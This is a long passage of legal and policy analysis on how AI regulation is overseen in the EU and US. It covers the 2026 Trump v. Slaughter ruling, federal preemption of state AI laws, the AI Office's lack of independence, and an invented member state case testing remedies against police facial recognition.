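Voting research can support a few claims about how to design oversight, but almost none about how large the effects of oversight would be for AI. For example, Ang's figure of four to eight points can't be used to estimate how much prior approval would help people whom a police algorithm might misidentify.

Prior approval works best when the overseer can detect those who skip it. Voting rules are public because officials have to tell people where and how to vote, so somebody would notice if a county moved a polling station without approval. But an interior ministry can change the threshold at which its software flags a person without telling anyone, and the change may arrive in a routine update. Overseers can detect unapproved AI laws and large AI purchases, but they are much less able to detect unapproved changes to software settings.

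Researchers can also count votes in every county before and after a change, but AI oversight has no comparable measure. Complaints may rise because systems got worse or because people began to trust the regulator, and fines are similarly ambiguous. The infringement statistics show how hard it is to infer compliance from enforcement, since 20 years of data haven't settled whether fewer cases mean fewer breaches.

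Federal oversight of voting also had support that an EU equivalent would lack. Federal judges could block a state's election rule directly. In the 1960s, federal officials could also register voters themselves if local officials refused, whereas the Commission has no officials to send into a police station.

The AI Act may soon allow a more direct comparison, because the July 2026 amendments divided otherwise similar systems between the AI Office and national authorities according to who built the underlying model. Researchers could compare how quickly complaints about each group are answered, and whether the difference is larger in countries where the government controls the courts. Companies might choose their model with the supervisor in mind, which would bias the comparison, so the systems already on sale in July 2026 would be the best to follow.

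## When the higher level of government loses its independence

A backstop only helps if the central body is more willing to enforce the rules than the member it corrects. People in the United States now disagree sharply about whether the federal government meets that condition. Since January 2025, President Donald Trump has removed members of two federal supervisory bodies and tried to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. His supporters say an elected president is taking charge of the executive branch, while his critics say he is removing checks on his own power.

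The dispute affects Europe because the EU relied on both bodies to protect Europeans' personal data. It also raises doubts about the independence of EU-level oversight, since the AI Office has never had the legal protection that the American officials lost.

### Removals at two American regulators

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is a five-member body that checks whether American counter-terrorism programmes respect privacy. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one Republican and no quorum. The law describes the board as independent but doesn't specify when a president may remove its members. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled the removals unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

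The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is much clearer. The FTC enforces consumer protection and competition law, including against AI companies. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the president may remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump removed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and he cited his powers under Article II of the Constitution. The ABA Journal describes the removals as part of a wider campaign to replace perceived liberals at independent agencies with loyalists.

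Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered the case. Justice Elena Kagan objected that Trump could now "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), holding that the limit on removing commissioners was unconstitutional. The majority also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent federal agencies. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump has also fired Democrats from agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products. Those officials now have little hope of returning.

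The Court left open whether Congress can still protect the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. In a separate case that day, it found that Trump hadn't given a Federal Reserve board member a proper chance to answer the accusations against her, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

### Does the threat of removal corrupt a regulator or keep it honest?

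Chief Justice John Roberts based the majority opinion on accountability. The Constitution gives executive power to one president, who answers to the voters, so officials who use that power have to answer to the president. Otherwise, voters can't tell whom to blame when enforcement goes wrong. Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent, because officials who needn't fear the president often follow Congress instead. The FTC has substantial power, since it enforces some 80 statutes and has collected billions of dollars in penalties. If Congress could shield FTC members from the president, Roberts reasoned, it could also shield the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and most of the Justice Department.

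In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a conservative defence of the ruling, Smith (2026) stresses that any president has the power to remove commissioners. A Democratic president could use it against commissioners who refused to investigate AI companies.

According to Ballotpedia, Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote for the three dissenters that Congress may limit the grounds for removal. On that view, the removals weakened democratic control, because an elected Congress had passed the limits and earlier presidents had accepted them for decades.

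Germany made the accountability argument before the EU Court of Justice in 2010, claiming that elected governments had to oversee its data protection authorities. The Court replied that democracy allows public bodies outside the normal chain of command, as long as the law binds them, judges can review their decisions and parliament keeps some influence, for example by choosing their heads. In the later case about Hungary's data protection commissioner, the Court treated the threat of early removal as a danger in itself, whereas Roberts treats much the same threat as the way voters keep control.

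Both effects are real, and which is stronger probably depends on what voters can see. A president who drops a famous case against an AI company may lose votes over it. But hardly anyone would hear that a regulator had decided not to examine software used by the president's own immigration service, so the accountability argument is weakest for the state's own AI.

### The effect on data transfers to the United States

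EU law restricts sending personal data to countries that don't protect it about as well as the EU does. The Commission can declare a country's protection adequate, which lets companies transfer data there freely. The EU Court of Justice struck down two such declarations for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. The Commission adopted a third in July 2023, which covers companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

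Under this scheme, the FTC holds most of these companies to their privacy promises. The oversight board was to review whether the intelligence services follow new limits on surveillance and whether a new complaints system works. The removals therefore affected both parts of the scheme.

The EU's General Court upheld the framework against its first challenge in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). But the judges examined the facts as they stood in 2023, so they didn't assess the effect of the removals. Philippe Latombe, the French politician who brought the case, appealed.

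The European privacy group noyb, whose founder Max Schrems brought the two earlier challenges, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the Slaughter ruling has destroyed the framework's legal basis. But American and Commission officials told a conference in November 2026 that the ruling didn't threaten the framework's core functions, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

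The officials can argue that the FTC still has the same powers and that EU law requires essentially equivalent protection, not identical institutions. But EU law also requires the Commission to consider whether the other country has effective independent supervisors. An FTC whose members the president can remove at will would fail the test that the Court applied to Hungary. noyb seems to have the better argument on independence, though the Court could still find the protection adequate overall.

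Companies can keep using the framework until the Commission or the Court ends it. The Commission has strong reasons not to act first. Thousands of companies depend on the transfers, and ending them would start a serious trade dispute. The Commission can therefore choose forbearance towards another government as well as towards EU member states.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The United States has no general AI law, so states have written their own. Federal law can override state law (preemption), but this normally requires an act of Congress or a valid rule based on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

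Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Agencies also had to consider offering other grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws while they received the money. The EU uses conditionality to make members follow common rules, but here the federal government was using it to get states to refrain from regulating AI.

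The order makes a serious case for a single standard. Complying with fifty sets of rules costs a start-up much more, relative to its size, than it costs Google. A developer can't easily build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect regulate everyone, including people who can't vote there. The order also argues that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and that bans on "algorithmic discrimination" may force models to give false answers. The EU made a similar market argument for passing the AI Act instead of leaving member states to write their own AI laws.

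The EU passed the AI Act first, whereas Trump's order attacks state laws before any national standard exists. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor the FTC can override state laws without Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC also argues that the states are the only governments protecting people from harmful AI, and that a weak national standard would leave a gap in that protection.

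The order required the FTC's chair to explain when federal law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. It thus decided most of the conclusion in advance for a supposedly independent regulator. EU law would forbid doing this to a data protection authority. On 1 July 2026, two days after the Slaughter ruling, the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed statement. According to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*, the FTC warned companies that steering a model's outputs to comply with a state law could deceive consumers. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, reply that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth.

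The proposal's main example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, 2026). In April, Elon Musk's company xAI had sued Colorado over the law, and the Justice Department had joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection by making developers discriminate by race and sex (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law*, 2026). In May, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker law that mostly requires companies to notify people. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change, but the governor had wanted changes since he signed the original law in 2024.

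Minnesota has kept its law banning AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to the law. In September a federal judge refused to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, so the decision does little to clarify how far federal power extends. xAI has appealed, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (AI Challenge Watch).

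By the end of November 2026 the task force had not won a ruling against a state AI law, the FTC's statement was still a proposal, and Congress had passed nothing. States had kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

### Bills that would set a floor or a ceiling

In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft AI bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged it the best federal framework yet for the most advanced AI but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. One campaigner complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing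 the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their rules for organisations that use AI, and for their own purchases of it. In November, while the bill was still in committee, Trahan proposed that it override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control the House from January, so this version has better prospects there than one that also overrides stronger state laws. Three leading senators were negotiating a separate bill that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They had published no text by mid-September.

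The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how a strong central power can create a single point of failure. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the bill (2026), a cabinet secretary could restrict an advanced model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million a day. If the secretary, whom the president can dismiss, decided not to act, no other federal official could restrict the model on those grounds.

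### The AI Office has no independence of its own

The AI Office belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy and isn't a separate legal body. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "quasi-agency" because it has some freedom in its daily work but no formal independence. The Commission created the Office by its own decision in January 2024. It appoints the Office's head as it appoints its other directors and can transfer that person to another post. The AI Act gives the head no fixed term and no protection from instructions by the Commission's leaders.

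The Office also has no guaranteed budget. It depends on the staff the Commission assigns to it and on money from the Commission's administrative budget and EU digital programmes, within limits that the Parliament and national governments set. By August 2028 the Commission must report on whether the Office needs more powers and resources, so it will be judging whether its own support for the Office is adequate, as national governments do for their authorities.

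The Commission has more protection. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and one captured member state nominates only one of the 27. That makes the AI Office fairly safe from a single hostile government, but it is much less safe from the Commission's own priorities. The Commission negotiates trade for the EU and also decides whether to fine American AI companies, so it could treat a company leniently to protect a trade deal. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

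### What a hostile majority could lawfully do

The Commission could stop enforcing the rules on general-purpose models without a new law. It could leave posts vacant, decline to open investigations or accept weak promises from companies. National authorities can ask it to act but can't act in its place. The scientific panel's independent experts can warn it about dangerous models, but as Marcelin notes, the Commission selects the experts and decides how to respond to their warnings.

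The Commission could also narrow the rules. Its guidelines influence how national authorities read vague terms, such as a "significant delay" in biometric identification. It can raise the threshold of computing power above which a model faces stricter duties, unless the Parliament or the governments object within three months. It can also remove a use from the high-risk list, but only if it shows that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that overall protection wouldn't fall.

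A hostile majority of governments in the Council would have less power on its own, because it couldn't order the Office to drop a case. It could cut the Commission's budget if the Parliament agreed. To weaken or postpone the Act, it would need both the Parliament's agreement and a proposal from the Commission, whereas the Commission alone could choose not to enforce it. The July 2026 amendments used this three-institution process to delay the high-risk duties, although the official aim was to give companies time to prepare.

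The remedies are also much better against excessive enforcement than against inaction. A company can challenge a fine in the EU courts. The Parliament or a government can sue the Commission for failing to act, but judges leave the Commission wide discretion over which cases to bring. The Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is too drastic a response to a neglected AI case.

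### Why the design of central power matters

A central body can correct one captured member, but if the central body fails, every member loses its protection. How serious that is depends on whether the central body only adds to national enforcement or can also block it. In an invented example, each national authority has a 10% chance of failing to act against an abuse, the central body has a 5% chance, and the failures are independent.

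| Arrangement | Enforcement fails if | Chance for one country |
|---|---|---|
| National authority alone | The authority fails | 10% |
| Central body alone | The central body fails | 5%, but everywhere at once |
| Either can act | Both fail | 0.5% |
| Central body can block the national authority | Either fails | 14.5% |

Giving the central body the power to act cuts the risk to a twentieth of its level with national authorities alone, but letting it block those authorities makes the risk higher than having no central body. The AI Office has sole charge of many systems, which corresponds to the second row. A federal ceiling on state laws is close to the fourth row, and a federal floor is similar to the third.

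Failures may not be independent, since the same political movement can win in several capitals and then in Brussels. If the central body also failed 30% of the time when a national authority did, the risk in the third row would rise to 3%, which is still much lower than with either body alone.

For harassment, the ranking of the last two rows is reversed. If 10% of national authorities and 5% of central bodies would abuse their powers against a newspaper, the newspaper faces a 14.5% risk when either can open a case and a 0.5% risk when both must agree. No single arrangement is best against both forbearance and harassment, so there is good reason to let several bodies start an investigation but make their later actions easy to challenge.

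### Would an independent EU agency help?

An agency with its own budget and a head only judges could dismiss would be harder to influence through trade talks or a change of commissioner. The European Data Protection Supervisor has similar protection. EU case law limits how much discretion an agency may have, but lawmakers have given the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority real powers over companies.

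The agency's independence would still depend on the people who choose its leaders. The Parliament and the governments jointly appoint the Data Protection Supervisor, and when they backed different candidates in early 2025, the incumbent had to stay on after his term ended. If national supervisors made the agency's decisions instead, they might protect each other, as banking supervisors seem to have done. Lawmakers could also cut the agency's budget or rewrite its powers. The FTC's protection lasted 91 years until a single judgment ended it, so a rule in an ordinary EU regulation shouldn't inspire too much confidence either. An agency would probably solve the problem of a reluctant Commission, but not that of a hostile majority of lawmakers.

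### Several enforcers with overlapping powers

Overlapping enforcement helps most when the enforcers answer to different people. In 2003 Texas sought federal approval, or preclearance, for a new map of congressional districts. Career staff at the Justice Department concluded that it would harm minority voters, but the department's political appointees approved it anyway. Voters then sued under another part of the Voting Rights Act, and in 2006 the Supreme Court found one of the districts unlawful. The lawsuit partly made up for the failure of federal review, but Texas had already held an election using the map.

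The EU has some of this overlap, since data protection authorities keep their own powers over AI that uses personal data, and people can sue companies in national courts. The overlap is again weakest for the state's own AI, because the remaining enforcers may all answer to the same government. It also costs companies money, since two regulators may ask for the same documents and then disagree about what they show.

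### A right to be stricter than the centre

Giving states a legal right to set stricter rules, as Trahan's proposed floor would, is much safer than relying on uncooperative federalism. Someone would still have to decide which state laws are "more protective", which can be hard. Supporters of Colorado's original law thought it protected people from discrimination, while the Justice Department argued that it caused discrimination. If a federal agency settled such disputes, the federal government could use that power to block stricter state laws, so courts would be a better choice.

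A captured member state could also abuse the right to set stricter rules. A government like Orbán's could write unusually strict labelling rules for AI in news media and enforce them against its critics. The risk is lower when the stricter rule limits what the state itself may do. The AI Act lets member states restrict remote biometric identification more tightly than the EU does, while its rules for companies leave much less room for national additions. A country can therefore forbid its own police to use facial recognition even if the Commission loses interest.

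## Proposed designs, run through a worked case

Reformers worry about governments that want their police to use facial recognition and also control whoever supervises that use. Some of their proposals would make the supervisor harder for the government to control, while others would let people outside the government bypass the supervisor.

### Independence for every AI authority

In June 2024, shortly before the AI Act entered into force, 34 civil society groups asked the Commission to declare that no government may give instructions to an AI authority, including a country's contact point. They made the request in *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act* (2024), a letter from the European consumer organisation BEUC, which also wrote to the member states that day. CAIDP Europe, a digital policy group that co-signed the letter, repeats the case in *Call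 for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*.

The groups cited Denmark and Italy. Denmark had chosen its Agency for Digital Government, which also carries out the government's plans for the digital public sector. Italy had chosen two government agencies. According to the letter, a social media post had recently shown the head of one of them at a rally for the governing party. The groups accept that ministries may run the inspectorates for other products, but argue that AI affects people's lives too much for that model and that governments eager to lead in AI have a reason to supervise it leniently.

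The main objection is that giving each of the roughly 2,000 authorities that CMS counts a protected head and its own budget would be a huge reorganisation for little benefit, because most of them probably inspect ordinary products. It seems more sensible to require full independence only of authorities that supervise public bodies, including the welfare offices and schools that Article 74(8) leaves out.

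Data protection authorities have proposed a simpler solution, in which they would oversee many of the high-risk systems. They already have the legal independence and some experience with AI, according to the French authority's *AI Act: Data Protection Authorities want to be in charge of high-risk systems*. This would avoid building new institutions, but a government that had captured its data protection authority would control nearly all AI oversight.

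A Commission statement also couldn't achieve what the groups wanted. Article 70 doesn't expressly ban instructions, so the Commission could only say how it reads the article and what it would argue in court. An actual ban would need new legislation.

### One large case instead of many small ones

Kim Lane Scheppele proposed the "systemic infringement action" on Verfassungsblog (2013), a German website on constitutional law. The Commission would combine a state's separate breaches into one case and argue that together they violate the EU's founding values. A state that lost would have to undo the whole pattern rather than make small repairs to each law.

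In *EU Values Are Law, after All*, Scheppele, Kochenov and Grabowska-Moroz develop the idea and add that the EU should deduct the resulting fines from the state's EU funds. They complain that the Commission took Hungary to court over the tax on home-made fruit brandy while the country's constitutional checks were collapsing.

The precedents come from environmental law. In a case decided in 2005, the Commission showed that 12 waste sites in Ireland were breaking a directive that had been in force for nearly 25 years. The Court took the number of sites as evidence that the Irish authorities tolerated the breaches, whereas a single bad site could have been its operator's fault. The Commission documented 4,866 illegal dumps in its case against Italy. Other cases failed because it had investigated too few examples or couldn't show how long the breaches had lasted. In one against Greece, the Court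 held that two instances didn't establish an administrative practice.

For AI oversight, the waste cases may be more useful than the argument about values, because they show how to prove forbearance. One unanswered complaint about police software proves very little, but a dozen from different cities over two years would be much closer to the evidence about the Irish dumps, if the same authority was deciding cases against newspapers within weeks. Rights groups could start collecting such evidence now by filing complaints in a standard form and recording the dates.

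Scheppele's critics doubt that judges can do this job. In replies on Verfassungsblog, Matej Avbelj denies that courts, least of all supranational ones, can systematically protect the EU's values in practice. Paul Blokker likes the broad approach but thinks a purely legal one is insufficient and might be counterproductive. The record since then supports both sides. The April 2026 judgment against Hungary rested on a coordinated series of measures, but it came nearly five years after Hungary adopted them. A case that combined several laws with a regulator's inaction would be harder to prepare and probably no faster.

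The Commission could bring a systemic infringement action now, without treaty change. That is a big advantage over more ambitious designs because, as Scheppele (2015) points out in *Systemic Infringement Actions*, treaty change needs unanimity, so the governments it targets can block it.

### Takeover when set indicators are met

An automatic takeover would deal with the Commission's reluctance more directly. EU law would list signs that a national authority has failed, and once they appeared, a central body would take over some of the authority's work. Banking and anti-money-laundering law already contain takeover powers, but officials decide case by case whether to use them.

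The indicators are hard to choose. A missed deadline is easy to check but makes a poor trigger. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities even though its own consumer groups and regulators were calling for an appointment (Kroet, 2025). A trigger based on absence from the Commission's list of contact points in March 2026 would have caught 19 of the 27 member states, more than the AI Office could have supervised. Staffing levels are also a poor trigger, because a government can fill every vacancy with lawyers loyal to it.

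A narrower trigger would work better. The central body would forward a complaint to the national authority, and could take over that one case if the authority didn't issue a reasoned decision within 30 days. A captured authority could still meet the deadline with a poorly reasoned decision. Somebody would then have to judge whether the decision was good enough, which brings back the discretion that the automatic trigger was meant to remove.

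### Approval before a biometric law takes effect

Member states now have 30 days after adopting a law on real-time biometric identification to send it to the Commission. Prior approval would require them to have the law approved before it took effect, as preclearance did for American voting rules.

The EU has a milder version of this for product rules and online services. A government must send the Commission its draft and normally wait three months before adopting it. The Commission has no general veto, but since 1996 the EU Court has held that national courts must not apply a technical rule that the government didn't notify to the Commission. A person in court therefore only has to prove the failure to notify, not that the rule is bad. Hungary's parliament passed its facial recognition changes the day after their sponsors proposed them, so a waiting period alone would have made a difference.

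A government could avoid the prior approval requirement by describing its system as retrospective. The requirement would therefore have to cover every law that lets the police identify people in public by their faces, however long the matching takes.

### Evidence the government can't quietly change

In Hungary, nobody could find out what the police system did, and public registers and search logs would help with that problem. The European Commission's proposal for the July 2026 amendments would have let providers skip registration if they judged their own system not to be high-risk. The Parliament and the governments restored the duty to register, but their versions did not require providers to say where the system is on sale or why they consider it exempt. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* argues that these omissions make oversight harder.

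Police entries are secret anyway, so logs matter more. After each search, a system could log the time, the camera and the database it searched. To protect the log, it would then calculate a fingerprint of each log entry, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Each fingerprint would also depend on the previous one, so the entries would form a chain. Once an hour, the system would send the latest fingerprint to a body in another country.

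That body can't read the log or learn anyone's name. But if the ministry later deletes the searches made during a march, the remaining entries no longer produce the fingerprint stored abroad. Web browsers already rely on public logs that use a similar technique to expose fraudulent security certificates.

A ministry can still withhold the log despite the fingerprints, and they don't cover a second system that nobody connected. The law could address the first problem by letting courts presume against a state that can't produce a matching log, much as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Glukhin*.

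### What people can do without Brussels

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the breach didn't harm them. The authority must take the complaint into account. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, follows up complaints and uses them to plan its inspections. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision, so a minister who acts as the authority can put off acting on the complaint indefinitely.

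Data protection law is better for the complainant. If the authority doesn't report on the progress or outcome of a complaint within three months, the complainant can sue it. People can also sue the police directly for misusing their data. Anyone the police scan at a march should therefore file under both laws.

Collective actions spread the cost of a lawsuit and protect people who are afraid to put their names on one. Approved consumer organisations can use them to enforce the AI Act, among other laws. In cross-border cases, courts must accept organisations that another member state has approved, so a hostile government can't keep out an Austrian group by refusing to approve it. But these actions can be brought only against businesses that harm consumers, so they might be used against a bank over its credit-scoring software but not against a police force. Data protection law lets a nonprofit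 represent people against the police if they authorise it.

The most powerful route for private parties is a case before an ordinary national judge. Any national court can ask the EU Court what EU law means, and the highest courts generally must ask if the answer is unclear and matters to the case. The reply usually takes about a year and a half. In the meantime, the national judge can suspend the disputed law, even if the country's own rules forbid it, as the EU Court confirmed in 1990. A single district judge can therefore suspend a law within a week, while the Commission might need months to get the same result.

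This makes judges a target. In 2019 Hungary's supreme court declared one judge's questions to the EU Court unlawful, and the judge's superior opened disciplinary proceedings, later dropped. More than two years later, the EU Court held that the supreme court had no right to declare the questions unlawful and that judges must ignore such rulings. The EU Court's decision protects judges who want to send questions, but it can't make a judge loyal to the government want to send them, and the parties have no right to send questions themselves.

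If all the national courts are captured, three weaker routes remain. The Commission can sue the state over a supreme court's failure to refer a question, as it did successfully against France in 2018. The victim can apply to the European Court of Human Rights after the last useful domestic appeal. The victim can also sue the software company in the company's home country. That claim probably couldn't rely on the ban on real-time identification, because Article 5 forbids the police to use such a system but doesn't forbid its sale.

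### A treaty for countries outside the EU

People in Georgia, Norway or the United Kingdom can't use the AI Act against their own governments. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, could eventually give them something similar. It covers AI that public authorities use and private AI that affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It obliges each country to take measures to ensure that nobody uses AI to undermine its democratic institutions, including the independence of judges (Council of Europe, 2024). Countries needn't apply the convention to AI that protects their national security, but they must still respect human rights law when they use it.

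The convention also requires "adequate transparency and oversight". Each country must set up or choose bodies to monitor compliance, and these must be independent and have enough powers and staff. Article 70 of the AI Act requires roughly the same. But the convention has no court and no fines. Member countries report to a conference of governments and settle disputes by negotiation, so when a regulator has been captured, its own government writes the report.

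The convention isn't yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe (*Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* lists 21 signatories and one ratification as of October 2026. That ratification came from the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). It counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member of the Council of Europe.

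### Scenario testing in Thuringia

In summer 2023, Verfassungsblog tried to find weaknesses in legal safeguards before anyone exploited them. The far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) was leading the polls in the German state of Thuringia, which would vote in September 2024. The team asked how such a party could use existing law, following methods already seen in Hungary and Poland.

Verfassungsblog's *Das Thüringen-Projekt* (2025) describes how researchers held 140 conversations with politicians, officials, judges and others inside the institutions concerned. From these they built scenarios, meaning legally and politically plausible sequences of steps. In one set, the party stayed in opposition but became the largest group or won more than a third of the seats. In the other, it controlled certain ministries or the premier's office. The team then looked for the rule that made each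 step possible and asked whether parliament could change it in time. The project cost about €708,000, roughly three-quarters of it for staff.

Verfassungsblog's *Why the AfD Takeover Could Begin Much Sooner Than Many Realize* (2023) warned that the party might gain power through the little-noticed office of president of parliament, without forming a government. Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Protecting Public Broadcasters from the AfD* summarises another scenario, in which a state premier ends the treaties behind public broadcasting with a signature, without asking parliament.

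In April 2024 the team advised the Thuringian parliament to change its rules of procedure before the election, but it didn't. The AfD came first, and on 26 September its oldest member chaired the opening session and refused to let the majority vote on changing the rules. The session broke up in chaos. On 27 September the state's constitutional court ruled for the majority, and the next day parliament elected a president from another party. Maximilian Steinbeis, who led the project, writes that events followed the team's scenario almost exactly.

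So the project predicted the problem correctly but didn't prevent it. The team did run 67 workshops, some for judges, prosecutors and teachers, and helped two other organisations launch a scheme that supports people who want to challenge abuses of the law in court. Steinbeis also testified in the federal parliament on a proposal to write protections for Germany's Constitutional Court into the constitution. Parliament adopted it that December, but the main parties had already agreed on it, so the project deserves little of the credit.

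The team's account of its own success deserves some caution, since the team published many scenarios and the confirmed one is the easiest to remember. Still, the effort the method takes is small compared with the harm from a lost election or a five-year court case. Resilience through anticipation, as Zillessen (2025) calls it in *Die vorbereitete Demokratie*, would suit the AI Act well because lawmakers can still change most of its high-risk rules before they apply.

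### An invented case under today's rules

Arvenia is an invented EU member state. Its digital minister is its only AI authority. The ruling party chose the head of the data protection authority and most of the supreme court, but some lower judges are independent. On Day 0, parliament allows the police to scan faces live at any protest that "may disturb public order", which Article 5 plainly forbids. The opposition marches every week from Day 20, and a general election is due on Day 90.

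| Day | Who can act | What they can do | Where the government can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Complain to the minister under Article 85 | The minister never replies |
| 1 | Data protection authority | Inspect the police and ban the scanning | Its loyal head sees no grounds |
| 20 | A court or independent body | Refuse permission to scan the first march | The police go to a friendly court |
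| 21 | Commission | Send a first formal letter | It can't, but it can answer slowly |
| 30 | Commission | Expect to have received the law | The government sends it on the last day |
| 45 | A fined marcher | Ask a judge to suspend the law and consult the EU Court | It cancels the fine, or wins in the supreme court |
| 92 | Another government | Sue Arvenia | It can't, but it can offer that government a favour |
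| 130 | EU Court | Order the police to stop | The police can disobey, at the price of a daily fine |

The EU Court's order comes on Day 130 only if every step matches the fastest precedents. The Commission's first letter takes three weeks, as in the dispute over Hungary's data protection commissioner. The lawsuit follows 92 days later and the order 17 days after that, as in the case of Poland's Supreme Court judges. By then the election is over and the police have scanned 16 marches, ten of them before the vote. A full judgment would come around Day 1,280 at the pace of the median prominent case.

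Arvenia's choice of a minister to oversee police AI is unlawful, but nobody has a quick remedy. Other governments can sue, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026) notes, but they must first take the matter to the Commission and allow it up to three months. They rarely want to sue. In December 2020 the Dutch parliament urged its government to bring a case against Poland, but no case followed. Regulators abroad can't use the ban against the seller, and the AI Office probably has no role, since few face-matching products are built on a general-purpose model.

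The independent lower judge is the best hope before the election. Arvenia can avoid that judge completely by scanning everyone and fining no one.

### The same case under a redesigned regime

Suppose the EU has adopted five changes. Authorities that supervise public bodies must meet the data protection standard, so Arvenia has replaced the minister with a new authority, also headed by a loyalist. No law on police facial recognition takes effect until the Commission approves it or lets 60 days pass. The police system sends a fingerprint of its log to an EU register every hour. An EU body can take over a complaint that a national authority leaves undecided for 30 days. The Commission has publicly committed to two-week deadlines when a state uses an unapproved system.

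If Arvenia obeys, its police scan no marches before the Commission rejects the law on Day 60. The table covers the case in which Arvenia disobeys and they start on Day 20.

| Day | Who can act | What they can do | Where the government can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | EU register | Store the log's fingerprints | The police use a system that nobody connected |
| 20 | Any national judge | Treat the unapproved law as having no effect | The supreme court reverses the decision |
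| 22 | Commission | Send a first formal letter with a two-week deadline | It can't |
| 51 | EU body | Take over a marcher's complaint | The police refuse access to the server room |
| 52 | Commission | Sue and ask for an interim order | It can't |
| 60 | Commission | Reject the law | It can sue, but the law stays suspended |
| 69 | EU Court | Order the police to stop | The police can disobey, at the price of a daily fine |

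Under the redesign, the order arrives three weeks before the election, after the police have scanned seven marches instead of 16. The Commission can already set two-week deadlines, so the redesign saves time mainly by making the breach easy to prove. The Commission only has to show that the police searched faces under an unapproved law, without establishing whether the match took ten minutes or ten hours.

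The gain is therefore largest against a government that breaks the spirit of the rules but still wants a legal basis for its actions. Orbán's government often behaved this way, though not on asylum. If a government ignores judges altogether, the outcome is the same in both tables.

Instead of passing a law, a more careful Arvenian government would let the intelligence service run the cameras, cite national security and give names to the police by telephone. None of the five changes would stop that, and the register would show no use of the cameras that afternoon. The marchers would have to rely on a leak, a case in Strasbourg or the next government's willingness to open the files.

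The redesign also has a central weakness. If the Commission let the 60 days pass because it needed Arvenia's vote on something else, the law would take effect on Day 61. Article 5 would still ban the scanning, but the government could tell judges that the Commission hadn't objected. Reversing the default, so that silence meant refusal, would remove this risk, but it would also let the Commission veto a law by doing nothing.

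### What the redesign would cost

Four of the five changes would need legislation, which a qualified majority of governments could pass with the Parliament, so Arvenia couldn't veto them. It could challenge them in court, and the change most vulnerable to a challenge would be taking over the supervision of a police force.

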